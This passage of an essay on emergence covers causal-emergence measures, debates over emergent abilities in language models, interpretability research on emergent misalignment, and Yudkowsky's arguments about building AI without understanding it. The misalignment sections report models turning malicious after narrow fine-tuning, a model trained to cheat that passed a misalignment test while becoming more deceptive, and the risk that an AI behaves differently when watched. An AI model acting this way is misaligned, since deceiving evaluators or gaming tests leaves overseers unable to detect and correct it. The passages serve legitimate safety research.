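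Hoel also describes a network of six logic gates that involves no randomness, but in which many different states lead to the same next state. Its effective information rises from 2.43 bits to 3 when he groups the gates. He took such cases as a challenge to the assumption that the most detailed causal model of a system is always the best.

### Where the extra information comes from

In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)* (2017), the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the effect "a normalization issue". Hoel's detailed calculation starts the system in state 8 one time in eight, while his coarse one starts it there half the time. Aaronson thought a fair comparison should use the same starting probabilities for both. The detailed description can then never do worse, because anyone who knows the exact state can work out which group it belongs to.

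Applying each set of starting probabilities to both descriptions shows how much of the gain comes from this choice:

| Chance of starting in state 8 | Eight separate states | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0.54 bits | 0.54 bits |
| 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Hoel compared the top left of the table with the bottom right. Within either row, grouping the states neither adds nor loses anything, so the whole difference between those two cells comes from the change of row. The useful fact about this system is that grouping its states loses nothing.

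Hoel had anticipated part of the objection. He argued that choosing a coarse model changes which interventions a researcher makes, much as an engineer improves communication over a noisy line by choosing signals that are hard to confuse. Using all eight states as separate signals would produce many errors, while using only A and B would produce none. But an engineer with the detailed description can choose the same two signals, and needs that description to know which ones won't be confused. Hoel also showed that no coarse model can exceed the capacity of the detailed system when that system is used in the best possible way.

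He sent Aaronson a five-page response, but Aaronson did not change his mind. Aaronson did not object to higher-level causes. He was happy to say that he scratched his nose because it itched, and thought even the most orthodox reductionist would agree. He denied only that such explanations were a problem for reductionism.

### Later versions of the measure

Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, accepts that a theory of emergence should not depend on uniform starting probabilities. He still recommends them, because a person testing a light switch tries "on" and "off" equally often, without weighting them by the number of atoms involved. But he now directly measures how reliably causes produce their effects and how specific effects are to their causes. In the version based on information theory, this amounts to dividing effective information by log₂ *n*, the most that a system with *n* states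 could have.

The eight-state system scores 0.54/3, or 0.18, in full detail. Grouped into A and B, it scores 1 with equal chances of starting in either, and 0.54 with Aaronson's matching probabilities. Hoel is therefore right that the new measure still shows a gain after Aaronson's change, though a smaller one. But this gain comes from dividing by a smaller maximum. With the matching probabilities, the forecaster has the same 0.54 bits under either description, which is 18 per cent of the three-bit maximum for eight states and 54 per cent of the one-bit maximum for two. The coarse description gives more information relative to its size but no more in total, so Aaronson's point about reductionism still stands.

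Cosma Shalizi's notebook *Emergent Properties* defines one set of variables as emerging from another if the first is a function of the second and can be predicted more efficiently, in a sense that information theory makes precise. Shalizi, who remains a reductionist, proved that the thermodynamics of a simple ideal gas emerges in this sense from the statistical mechanics of its atoms.

Fernando Rosas and colleagues ask whether a level of description runs independently of the levels below it, as software does. A programmer can usually predict what a program will do next from its own state, without knowing the voltages in the chip. The groups A and B pass this test because knowing which of the seven states the system is in does not help anyone predict the next group. Grouping states 1 to 4 together and 5 to 8 together fails the test, because a system in the second group has a 4/7 chance of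 moving to the first if it is in state 5, but no chance if it is in state 8. Hoel objects that this test only identifies accurate summaries and does not measure what a level contributes as a cause, but an accurate summary may be enough for someone who wants to know what to expect.

*Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) describes a correction to effective information under which the coarse states must also predict the detailed ones to a chosen accuracy. Whether Hoel's example still counts as emergent then depends on the accuracy required, since someone who knows only that the system is in A has a one-in-seven chance of guessing its exact state. Researchers also need shortcuts to do the calculations for large systems, because even eight states can be grouped in 4,140 ways. They have still found uses for the measures. According to the survey *Emergence*, Klein and colleagues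 applied Hoel's measure to networks of interacting proteins from more than 1,800 species.

These measures meet one of Yudkowsky's demands, because they rule out emergence in some systems. If every state of a system leads to exactly one next state, and no two lead to the same one, the system has no causal emergence under either version of Hoel's theory. Hoel accepts that fundamental physics might turn out to be like this. The measures do less well on the demand that a claim of emergence should help people predict something. Someone who knows only that a system has 0.46 bits of causal emergence can't tell which states it stays in. They would need the table of transition probabilities, which the researcher already needed to calculate the number.

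### Emergent abilities in language models

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. As companies built models with more parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and trained them for longer, the models' average accuracy at predicting tokens improved quite steadily, but their scores on some tasks did not.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. The paper adapts the idea from Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher who had drawn on Anderson's *More Is Different* in forecasting AI. On a test of simple arithmetic, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models did not improve until they reached 68 billion, so the threshold did not depend on the task alone. The paper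 lists dozens of similar cases.

By this definition, nobody can foresee an emergent ability by extending the trend from smaller models. The word therefore marks a failure of prediction, much as Hempel and Oppenheim said it should. For example, even with 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Its builders suspected that the model's design was at fault and suggested training a different kind. Google later beat chance with PaLM, a model of similar design with 540 billion parameters.

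*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that most of these jumps came from researchers' choice of metric. Suppose a test gives credit for a ten-token answer only if all ten tokens are right. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of getting all ten right |
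|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

As accuracy per token rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the score for complete answers rises from about 0.11 to 0.60. The first model in the table gets half the tokens right, but it will probably score zero on a test of a hundred questions and appear to have no ability. These calculations assume that errors are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that they are not, but the curves they calculated on that assumption had much the same shape as the published ones.

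They then tested the idea on GPT-3 and its successors with two kinds of arithmetic problem. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the same outputs showed steady improvement. When they used many more test questions, even the smallest models got whole answers right more often than chance. They also looked at emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92 per cent appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer. They also produced apparently emergent abilities in image-processing networks by scoring them with sharp cutoffs.

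Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation a year earlier and called it incomplete at best. They confirmed that models were improving in ways their scores did not show, but they could not predict from this the model size at which scores would rise. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) also tested metrics that give partial credit, on two large sets of multiple-choice questions. Scores still stayed flat until the model's average error in predicting text fell below a certain level, and then rose. If that level is the same for other models, forecasters could watch for it. In 2026 the textbook-style survey *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

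A jump that depends on the metric can also matter in practice. Someone who needs a working program gets little benefit from one that is 95 per cent right. The same is true of a criminal who needs an AI system to carry out ten steps of an attack without a mistake. For these people, the relevant figures are those in the right-hand column of the table, which rise fast.

However the dispute ends, the explanation based on metrics predicts more than the label "emergent" does. Calling an ability emergent warns people to expect surprises from larger models, but doesn't help them predict which abilities will appear or when. Schaeffer and colleagues used the metrics explanation to predict what would happen if they changed the scoring, added test questions or lengthened the answers, and each prediction could have been wrong.

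### What would count as emergence in a language model

Krakauer and two colleagues, all affiliated with the Santa Fe Institute, object instead that most AI researchers who call an ability emergent mean only that it was sudden or surprising. They think this is true of most of the roughly 100 papers discussed in the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025). Suddenness proves little, since a program missing its last line of code may do nothing until someone adds the line, and nobody would call the result emergent. Emergence also doesn't require suddenness, since fluid dynamics describes water well whether or not the water has just changed abruptly.

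Krakauer and colleagues call a model's ability emergent if the model has formed a simpler internal description of its subject and uses that description to do the task. A researcher could then predict the model's behaviour from a few high-level quantities and ignore most of the individual parameters. They want evidence from inside the network, and list five signs to look for, including a reorganisation of the network as it grows and an ability to use what it learned from one task in another. They say only that "at least some" of the five should be present, so researchers could still disagree about whether a particular ability is emergent.

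Training makes claims of emergence harder to assess. Water molecules are nearly identical and follow simple rules, so any complicated pattern they form must come from their interactions. Krakauer and colleagues call this "knowledge-out" emergence. In a language model, training on an enormous amount of human writing has set each parameter individually. If the model can do arithmetic, it may have found a compact method, or the text may in effect have programmed it with many special cases. Krakauer and colleagues call emergence in systems that learn "knowledge-in" and think it needs stronger evidence, because good answers alone can't show which happened.

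One of their examples is OthelloGPT, a small model that learned the board game Othello from lists of legal moves. It never saw a board, but researchers found a representation of one in its internal activity. This looks like the compact description that Krakauer and colleagues want. But another study described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics", and Krakauer and colleagues saw only weak evidence that the model relied on it to choose moves. They also judged the evidence for emergence in language models in general to be provocative but incomplete.

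They also distinguished emergent abilities from emergent intelligence, which they defined as solving many problems with a few adaptable ideas. A calculator is very capable at arithmetic, but it can't adapt its methods to other problems. In 2025 they saw little reason to expect this kind of intelligence from language models. AI systems have since become much more capable, but high scores don't refute a claim about how a system gets its answers. Only research on the inside of the network can do that, and researchers have now done a good deal of this work on one strange behaviour.

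### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with a reply that contained insecure code. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as they expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this "emergent misalignment".

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI repeated and extended the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They asked their models 44 questions, such as what they would do if they ruled the world, and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people or promoted something illegal or unethical. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance and several other subjects produced the same effect as bad code, but more strongly.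 After training on bad advice about car maintenance, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Fine-tuning on correct advice had no such effect.

The effect can be large, and it also occurs in models from companies other than OpenAI. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 per cent. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which models from three companies became misaligned, in one case after researchers trained only a tiny add-on to the network.

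The word "emergent" passes Yudkowsky's deletion test here. "Misalignment" alone could refer to a model deliberately trained to be malicious, while "emergent misalignment" means that the malice spread from training on something narrower. The distinction is useful, though "unexpectedly broad misalignment" would convey it just as well. But nobody could have told from the word whether bad medical advice would also cause the misalignment, how much bad data it takes or how to reverse it, which are the questions Wang and colleagues went on to ask.

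### What the mechanism added

To find out what fine-tuning had changed, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that breaks down a model's internal activity into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at any one time. People can often work out what a feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it most. The researchers followed these steps:

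1. They compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and picked out the 1,000 features, from about 2.1 million, whose activity had increased most.
2. They artificially strengthened each of these features in the original model to see whether its answers became misaligned. This is called steering.
3. They kept the ten features with the strongest effect, and checked that weakening them made the misaligned models behave better.

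The most powerful feature responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, so Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others relate to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice. They suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. If fine-tuning then rewards it for bad advice, the easiest change is to strengthen a character who would give such advice. That character would also give bad advice on other subjects, such as robbing banks.

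Some independent evidence fits this account. The researchers trained a different model, one that writes out its reasoning before answering, to give wrong answers. References to playing a "bad boy" persona sometimes appeared in its reasoning. The researchers had given it only a numerical reward for each answer, with no malicious text to copy. These rewards seem unlikely to contain enough information to build a malicious character from nothing, but they could be enough to select one that already existed.

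They could also use the mechanism to detect misalignment. In the fine-tuned models they examined, the change in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the rest. They then varied the proportion of bad examples in the training data. Misaligned answers first appeared when 25 per cent of the health advice was wrong, or 75 per cent of the code was insecure. The feature was already clearly more active at 5 per cent, when the model still passed the test. It was also more active in a model they had trained to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored zero for misalignment on the 44 questions, but other tests showed it had become more deceptive.

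An alarm that goes off at 5 per cent bad data may be too sensitive for some purposes, since a model trained on that share gave no misaligned answers. Wang and colleagues also knew what behaviour they were looking for, which made the relevant features easier to find. Even without this advantage, when they used only the training examples and not the 44 questions, the toxic persona feature and three features related to sarcasm were among the 100 that had increased most. But they did not show that they could have recognised these four as the dangerous ones.

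The misalignment was easy to reverse. After 35 steps of training on secure code, the model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.1 per cent of the time. Training it on correct health advice instead reduced the rate to 0.5 per cent. This makes sense if the insecure-code training had strengthened one character at the expense of another, but the researchers found it by experiment and did not predict it from the features.

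Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues later found similar features in four other models whose parameters are public (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). Fine-tuning had strengthened features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened some related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. By steering a single feature, they could make an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, or bring a misaligned one almost back to normal. They then searched a million web pages for text that activated these features, and found many stories about villains and domination. This supports the idea that the characters come from the original training data.

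Ideally, knowing the mechanism would let people predict what fine-tuning will do to a model before they do it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) came closer to this. They recorded a model's internal activity as it read the test questions before any fine-tuning, and found that these records predicted how well aligned its answers to different questions would be afterwards. They describe some of their evidence as only a potential signal, so others need to test the method on new models and data.

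The account of the mechanism is still incomplete. The ten features do not all have the same effects. Strengthening the toxic persona feature makes GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate about facts, whereas strengthening one of the sarcasm features does reduce its accuracy. It is also not always clear what such measurements capture. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares a model's average internal activity during 50 misaligned answers with its activity during 50 aligned ones, and warns that the difference may partly reflect the content or style of the answers. Wang and colleagues thought researchers would need to trace how the features interact to understand how they produce behaviour.

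Even so, the toxic persona feature resembles the kind of high-level quantity Krakauer and colleagues asked for, one inside the network that helps people predict and control its behaviour without following every parameter. They did not discuss emergent misalignment, and they might want evidence that the feature captures more of what matters. But if it meets their standard, the misalignment is emergent in a stronger sense than Betley and colleagues could have known when they named it.

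## Whether intelligence must be understood before it is built or made safe

Nobody at OpenAI designed the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o. It developed during training, and researchers found it only later. In his essays of 2007 and 2008, Yudkowsky offered little hope to anyone who planned to build an intelligent machine this way, without knowing how it would work. His complaint about "emergence" was partly about how people were trying to build AI, so the success of deep learning is a test of that complaint.

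### Waiting for intelligence to emerge

The hope that Yudkowsky attacked was old. In an interview for Web of Stories, Hillis recalled that AI had always had two schools of thought, one of which expected intelligence to emerge from systems such as neural networks. Emmanuel Charpentier, a member of a mailing list, gave a typical version in 1998. He thought that artificial neural networks did so much with such simple parts that people could "easily predict the emergence of many more features", including memory, imagination and intuition. Yudkowsky (1998) was already arguing with him in *Classical AI vs. connectionism*. Others, such as those who expected the internet to wake up one day, put their hopes in size alone.

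These predictions relied on a comparison with the brain, which is also a vast network of simple parts. Yudkowsky objected that two things can share one property without sharing any other. An earthworm's brain is also a network of neurons, but earthworms are not very intelligent.

### A world that cannot add

Yudkowsky's *Artificial Addition* (2007) is a parable about people who can add but don't know how they do it. Their calculators look up answers in a table that experts have typed in by hand. The table covers numbers up to one hundred, so entering 200 + 200 returns an error. The best experts think it will take at least a century to build a calculator that adds as well as a twelve-year-old.

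Each speaker has a different plan for making a machine do arithmetic. One wants to store more facts, another wants a machine that reads them on the web, and a third wants to copy evolution. A fourth calls for a bottom-up approach, "some way to make arithmetic emerge". Another blames a lack of computing power and calculates that chips will be fast enough one morning in April 2031. A supporter of neural networks promises programs that will do arithmetic without their creators ever understanding how.

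Yudkowsky compared AI researchers to people who try to build a machine that adds without finding out what addition is. A table of sums for every pair of numbers from 0 to 100 needs 10,201 entries, while a child who knows the hundred sums of single digits and how to carry can add numbers of any length. Yudkowsky thought AI researchers lacked an insight of this kind, and that saying "It is emergent!" or "It is unknowable!" were two ways of not admitting it. He compared their schemes to shooting blindfolded at a distant target, and wrote, "Until you know your idea will work, it won't."

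A reader replied that a blind shot has a better chance of hitting the target than no shot. Another answered that AI is like William Tell's target, an apple on his son's head, so a near miss could be very unfortunate. That answer moved the discussion from whether blind shooting can succeed to whether anyone should try it, and much of the later argument about deep learning depends on distinguishing these two questions.

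### Neural networks in 2008

A year later Yudkowsky wrote an essay about the rivalry between neural networks and AI based on formal logic. The Perceptron, a neural network from 1957, multiplied each input by a weight, added up the results and gave one of two answers according to the sign of the total. It could separate two kinds of data only if a straight line, or its equivalent in more dimensions, could divide them. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert pointed out that it therefore couldn't compute even "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. If the four possible inputs are the corners of a square, the two true cases lie at opposite corners, and no straight line separates them from the other two.

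Networks with more layers can compute "exclusive or", but by Yudkowsky's count it took 17 years for anyone to find a good way to train them. The method, backpropagation, calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the network's error. It then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times.

Yudkowsky considered the mathematics behind neural networks deeper than that of most logic-based AI, but he objected to their promoters' argument that because logic had failed to produce intelligence, the answer must be neural networks. The failure of one method is little evidence for any particular alternative. If exactly one of a thousand methods works, and all are equally likely, eliminating one raises the chance of each of the others from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 999. He added that neural networks had also been failing to produce real AI for thirty years,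 though he did not think this proved anything either.

The argument is sound, but it gave readers little reason to expect much from neural networks. In the comments he called himself "no fan of neurons".

### Complexity and self-improvement

Yudkowsky also answered people who used the word "complexity" to argue that some kinds of AI were impossible. *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008) responds to one such argument, that a machine cannot make itself more intelligent without taking in information from outside.

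The argument starts from a fact about Kolmogorov complexity. If a deterministic program runs without any input, anyone can reproduce its state after *t* steps by starting it again and stopping it at step *t*. So

*K*(state after *t* steps) ≤ *K*(the program and its starting state) + *K*(*t*) + a constant.

Yudkowsky says that a closed system cannot increase its complexity. Strictly, it can gain the bits needed to specify the number of steps, *t*, but that is only about 40 bits for up to a trillion steps.

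The second step concerns the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. No single program can do this for every program. For any program meant to do so, someone can write a slightly longer one that runs it to predict its own behavior and then does the opposite. A program's complexity therefore limits the size of the problems it can solve without exception. The people Yudkowsky was answering concluded that a machine must become more complex to get better at mathematics, and that a closed machine can't become more complex.

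The conclusion does not follow, because the theorem only limits what a program can do, and actual programs may fall far short of that limit. The theorem allows a machine with 500 internal states to solve the halting problem for every machine with up to 50, but Yudkowsky would have been astonished by one that did. Extra complexity also need not make a program more capable. Feeding a computer many random bits greatly increases its Kolmogorov complexity but teaches it no mathematics.

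A simple program can also produce something very capable. Yudkowsky imagined a 400-bit program that simulates a universe where life evolves and civilisations spend trillions of years on science. By the mathematical measure of complexity, those civilisations together are simpler than the human who wrote the program. He thought the argument persuaded people because "complexity" already sounded like an explanation of intelligence, and they then attached to the word a theorem about something else.

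His reply refutes an alleged proof of impossibility, but it does not show that a real machine could improve itself much in isolation. He assumed unlimited computing power, and he accepted that a closed machine would still need to observe its surroundings to learn about them. Language models got their knowledge from an enormous amount of human writing.

### Loosemore's objection

The most direct challenge from complexity science came in September 2005, two years before the essays on emergence, when the AI researcher Richard Loosemore argued with Yudkowsky on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. Yudkowsky wanted to understand an AI's design well enough to be sure it would be "Friendly", his word at the time for safe and beneficial. In *The Relevance of Complex Systems*, Loosemore (2005) argued that this was impossible.

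He used "complex system" to mean a system of many simple parts that compute, exchange messages and adapt. Most such systems behave chaotically or freeze, but some show regular large-scale behaviour that nobody seems able to derive from the rules for the parts. His example was the Game of Life. He doubted that any equations could produce a list of all its regular forms, such as gliders, from its rule. He thought AI designers were assuming that parts that followed the rules of probability would add up to a mind that reasoned in the same way. He compared this to tiling a gently curved surface with flat tiles, which fit at first and then stop fitting.

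Yudkowsky asked for one specific prediction that the theory had made about minds. He also offered to explain how a Bayesian reasoner with unlimited computing power would handle any subtlety of intelligence Loosemore could name. Loosemore compared this to the way ancient astronomers could fit any planet's motion by adding more circles to its orbit. Yudkowsky answered that ellipses are better than circles upon circles because they are simpler. If ellipses took too much computation, astronomers might approximate them with circles, but they would still need to know that the planets moved in ellipses. He saw Bayesian reasoning as the ellipse, the ideal that a practical design approximates.

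Loosemore thought this missed the point, because he had never denied that an infinitely large computer could do it. He said that a working AI would have to form its own concepts from experience, and that every system he knew of with such adaptive parts became chaotic, dead or complex. He wrote that a mind that followed the same rules as its parts would be "an utter freak". In *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4* (2006), he called this a strong indication rather than a proof, and denied that it made AI impossible.

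Michael Wilson, who was working on AI design and spoke partly for Yudkowsky's institute, gave a better answer than Yudkowsky's in *Is complex emergence necessary for AGI?* (2005). He needed to predict only that an AI's goals would stay within certain bounds, not everything it would do, and he accepted any amount of emergence within those bounds. He hoped to achieve this by restricting how the parts could interact. The Game of Life partly supports him. No general method can predict what every pattern will do, but people have built working computers out of its gliders, and they know what these computers will do because they designed them to be predictable.

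Wilson admitted that he had not yet shown that such a design was practical. The companies that later built powerful AI instead trained neural networks, whose parts adapt to one another throughout training. The networks behaved in ways that nobody had derived from the training method. Loosemore was right about that, but his theory did not lead him to predict deep learning. It also relied on the "edge of chaos", which Mitchell and Crutchfield's experiments had already called into question.

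Yudkowsky and Loosemore disagreed less than they seemed to. Both thought that if people built a system without understanding it, they could not guarantee its behaviour. Loosemore advised looking for other evidence that such a system was safe, while Yudkowsky wanted people to build a different kind of system.

### Three different claims

The essays and emails claim that calling intelligence emergent does not explain it, that people cannot build intelligence without understanding it, and that they cannot make it safe without understanding it. Any of these claims could be true without the others, though readers often conflate them. For thousands of years, bakers did not know that yeast was alive, yet they made good bread that seldom hurt anyone. Saying that bread rises by emergence would not have explained why it rises.

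Yudkowsky asserted the claim about explanation many times and without reservation. He was less consistent about whether intelligence can be built without being understood. *Artificial Addition* comes close to saying that it cannot. *Seq Rerun Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, a page for people rereading the Sequences, summarizes his December 2008 essay as saying that to make progress, "you need to truly understand what it is that you are trying to make". But in the message that Loosemore answered in 2005, Yudkowsky had refused to call working without understanding completely futile, because "some technology does get built that way". Wilson went further, writing that it seemed entirely possible to build an AI by emergence, with enough brute force, neuroscience or luck, and that he and his colleagues would sleep better if it weren't.

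Yudkowsky thought it was possible in principle to build intelligence without understanding it, since natural selection had produced human intelligence that way. But he thought that people who tried to do this would almost certainly fail.

He told Loosemore that he had given up "blind exploration" because he was concerned with Friendly AI, and that from then on he would understand exactly what he was doing before he did it. In a 2008 book chapter on AI as a global risk, he wrote that neural networks are opaque and hard to make transparent, and that their inventors had not been thinking about long-term safety. He dreaded a world with powerful, well-developed AI techniques that could not produce a Friendly AI unless researchers redid three decades of work.

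### What deep learning did to the claims

The parable has aged badly because GPT-3 matched what two of its foolish speakers wanted. It learned arithmetic by reading the web, and it was a neural network that added without anyone knowing how. Its larger versions could do simple sums that the smaller ones could not, so the speaker who asked for more computing power also had a point.

*The world where LLMs are possible* (2023), a LessWrong post, tries to find Yudkowsky's mistake. Arithmetic is simpler than language, so learning to read is a strange way to learn to add. Yudkowsky seems to have assumed that intelligence is also simpler than language, with a core principle from which the other abilities follow. If intelligence is instead a bundle of abilities that includes language, learning from text is a sensible way to acquire much of it. The post treats the success of language models as evidence,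 though not proof, that intelligence is such a bundle.

A commenter replied that a model that can add does not make addition less confusing, because nobody can explain how the model adds, much as nobody can explain how a person does. This is correct, so the claim about explanation still holds. Someone who said in 2007 that intelligence would emerge from a large enough network would have made a correct prediction but could not have used it to choose a design or training data.

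The same commenter thought language models were not much evidence about whether intelligence must be understood before it is built either, since evolution had already made minds without understanding them. But evolution took billions of years, and AI companies did it in a few decades, which Yudkowsky had thought very unlikely.

The image of the blindfolded archer helps explain why Yudkowsky was wrong. A thief who guesses a ten-digit combination blindly may need ten billion attempts. If the lock clicks whenever a digit is correct, a hundred attempts are enough. Training a neural network is more like the second case, because backpropagation shows how to change every weight to reduce the error. An engineer can reach a small target this way without first knowing where it is. Yudkowsky had described the method accurately but did not expect it to achieve so much.

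One might defend Yudkowsky's view by asking what "understand" means. Someone once told him that Google's translation program was a triumph of mindless AI, because nobody on the team that built its Arabic translator spoke Arabic. Yudkowsky replied that the team understood its algorithms, so its ignorance of Arabic mattered no more than the poor chess of the people who programmed the chess computer Deep Blue. By that standard, the builders of language models also have an important kind of understanding, because they know how training works. But they do not understand the procedures that the trained network uses, and the neural-network supporter in the parable proposed to do without that understanding.

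### The charge that the critique misled its holders

Critics on LessWrong have said that Yudkowsky was wrong about neural networks. One collected his remarks about them and asked whether anyone who expected the modern neural network revolution could have written them. A defender answered that Yudkowsky had been attacking bad arguments for neural networks, and that the networks of 2007 needed several more ideas to do what today's can. The defender conceded that the remarks counted against Yudkowsky's judgement of which research would succeed, but not necessarily against his judgement of which research would be safe.

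The defender also suggested that if Yudkowsky had foreseen how powerful neural networks would become, he would probably have kept it to himself, because he thought them dangerous. The critic objected that someone who wanted to keep a dangerous idea quiet could have avoided the subject, and that it is odd to give people credit for predictions they never made.

It is harder to show that the criticism of "emergence" caused the mistake. The criticism gives a reason to be dissatisfied with the word as an explanation when a network succeeds, but no reason to expect the network to fail. A hostile reviewer of Yudkowsky's later work noted that mainstream AI researchers also had low expectations of deep learning in 2008, and few of them can have got that view from his blog. But he did use the two arguments together. In the parable, he mocks the person who wants arithmetic to emerge and the person who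 wants to train a network for the same kind of foolishness, and a reader who agreed about one would easily have agreed about the other.

The early texts give good support to the reply that opacity was the danger all along. In 2005, Wilson listed techniques that he called powerful but hard or impossible to use in a verifiably safe AI, including a type of neural network. In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky makes the same complaint about opacity. The reply therefore isn't an excuse invented after deep learning succeeded, though Yudkowsky's doubts about whether neural networks would work were still mistaken.

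### Grown, not crafted

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI made with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The online *Resources for Chapter 2*, which accompany the chapter "Grown, Not Crafted", explain that AIs are code running on computers but unlike handcrafted software. Engineers build the process that adjusts a model's numbers, and the model's behavior grows out of that process. Yudkowsky and Soares thus take it for granted that companies can build capable AI without understanding it.

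*Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* argues that intelligence can probably be understood, although nobody understands it yet. It compares intelligence to fire, which seemed mysterious for thousands of years. Fire burned in similar ways in many places, which hinted that it had a regular cause people might discover. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* opens with the answer "No". It then attacks the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz for telling the British Parliament that recent advances had solved the problem of AI's opacity. Researchers who study the inside of AI models publicly rejected that claim.

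People who build AI describe it in similar terms. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes that when a model summarises a financial document, nobody knows precisely why it chooses one word over another. He quotes his co-founder Chris Olah, who says that AI systems "are grown more than they are built" and calls their internal mechanisms "emergent". Yudkowsky would have little reason to object to this use of the word, because it means that no engineer designed the mechanisms, and Amodei presents it as an admission of ignorance.

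Yudkowsky and Soares think the problem with growing an AI is that its makers cannot control what they get. Their example in *What Good Does Knowledge of LLMs Do?* is Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI that began calling itself MechaHitler in July 2025. They think it would be bad if xAI had caused this on purpose, and bad in a different way if xAI had been trying to change something else and could not predict the effect. Emergent misalignment shows that such accidents happen.

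These cases show that makers sometimes lose control, but not that safety requires understanding. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they could judge its safety from what happened to their patients. OpenAI's researchers likewise found by experiment that brief training on good examples reversed emergent misalignment. One reader of *Artificial Addition* made a similar point, that William Tell must have practised on less dangerous targets before he aimed at the apple.

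Experience with present AI systems helps make later ones safe only if the systems are similar and researchers can tell when their methods have failed. Unlike a drug, an AI might behave differently when it is being watched, and the model that OpenAI's researchers trained to cheat passed their main test of misalignment even though it had become more deceptive. If a sufficiently powerful AI went wrong, there might be no second attempt. The claim that intelligence must be understood before it can be made safe is therefore weak for present systems whose failures people can survive and correct. It is much stronger for the systems that Yudkowsky and Soares fear, and no experiment on today's models can settle it.

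### How much researchers can see

In 2008 Yudkowsky remarked that a neural network was in one respect easier to analyse than a logic program whose facts came from human operators, because more of the thinking took place on a chip where he could look at it. Researchers now look inside neural networks, and have made enough progress that in 2026 Vetter and colleagues could make a well-behaved model misbehave by adjusting a single persona feature.

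Finding a feature that controls one known behaviour is real understanding by Yudkowsky's test, because it changes what people should expect a model to do. But this understanding is narrow, because researchers can find such a feature without knowing how the rest of the model works. Nobody could use the results to list everything else the same models might do.

According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Google DeepMind calls its own tools for this work "a microscope" and uses them to look for differences between a model's reported reasoning and what is happening inside it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that checking models for hidden problems was "starting to get really hard", and that auditors would need new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability, to keep up. As the models they study become more capable, Hubinger's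 auditors are trying to gain the kind of understanding that Yudkowsky wanted people to have before they built anything.

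## Complexity-science ideas that alignment researchers have reconsidered or adopted

Some of the tools for looking inside neural networks come from complexity science, which Habryka had called "usually a trap". A few people in or near the rationalist community changed their minds about the whole field, while others adopted only one of its ideas or methods.

### A definition that tied the topics together

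Garrett Baker described his change of mind in *On Complexity Science*, a LessWrong post from April 2024. Nobody in the field would tell him simply what it was about, and much of what they said, such as "edge of chaos", sounded to him like "woo". A textbook compared the field to a half-excavated mosaic in which experts could already recognise a scene from, say, the *Odyssey*, but it never described the scene that complexity scientists thought they could see. Its formal definition was about systems whose parts and links change together, which Baker thought could describe any dynamical system.

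The range of topics, from economics and neuroscience to chemistry, also puzzled Baker. He wrote an imaginary conversation in which a spokesperson criticises economists for their simplifying assumptions, then admits that complexity scientists also simplify, run simulations of toy scenarios and usually conclude that something is hard to predict. When Baker asks whether complexity science is mainly a guide to the limits of discovery, the spokesperson cites the economic complexity index, which leaves him more confused.

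Krakauer's definition of complexity as the study of teleonomic matter cleared this up for Baker, who found it in a podcast and credited Ammann with the tip. Krakauer said that complexity scientists have to "theorize about theorizers", and asked listeners to imagine how hard physics would be if particles could think. Baker then saw every topic on the list as part of one question, which was how particles would interact if they could "think". Physics, chemistry and probability theory provide the basic mathematics, while economics, sociology and AI provide higher-level cases.

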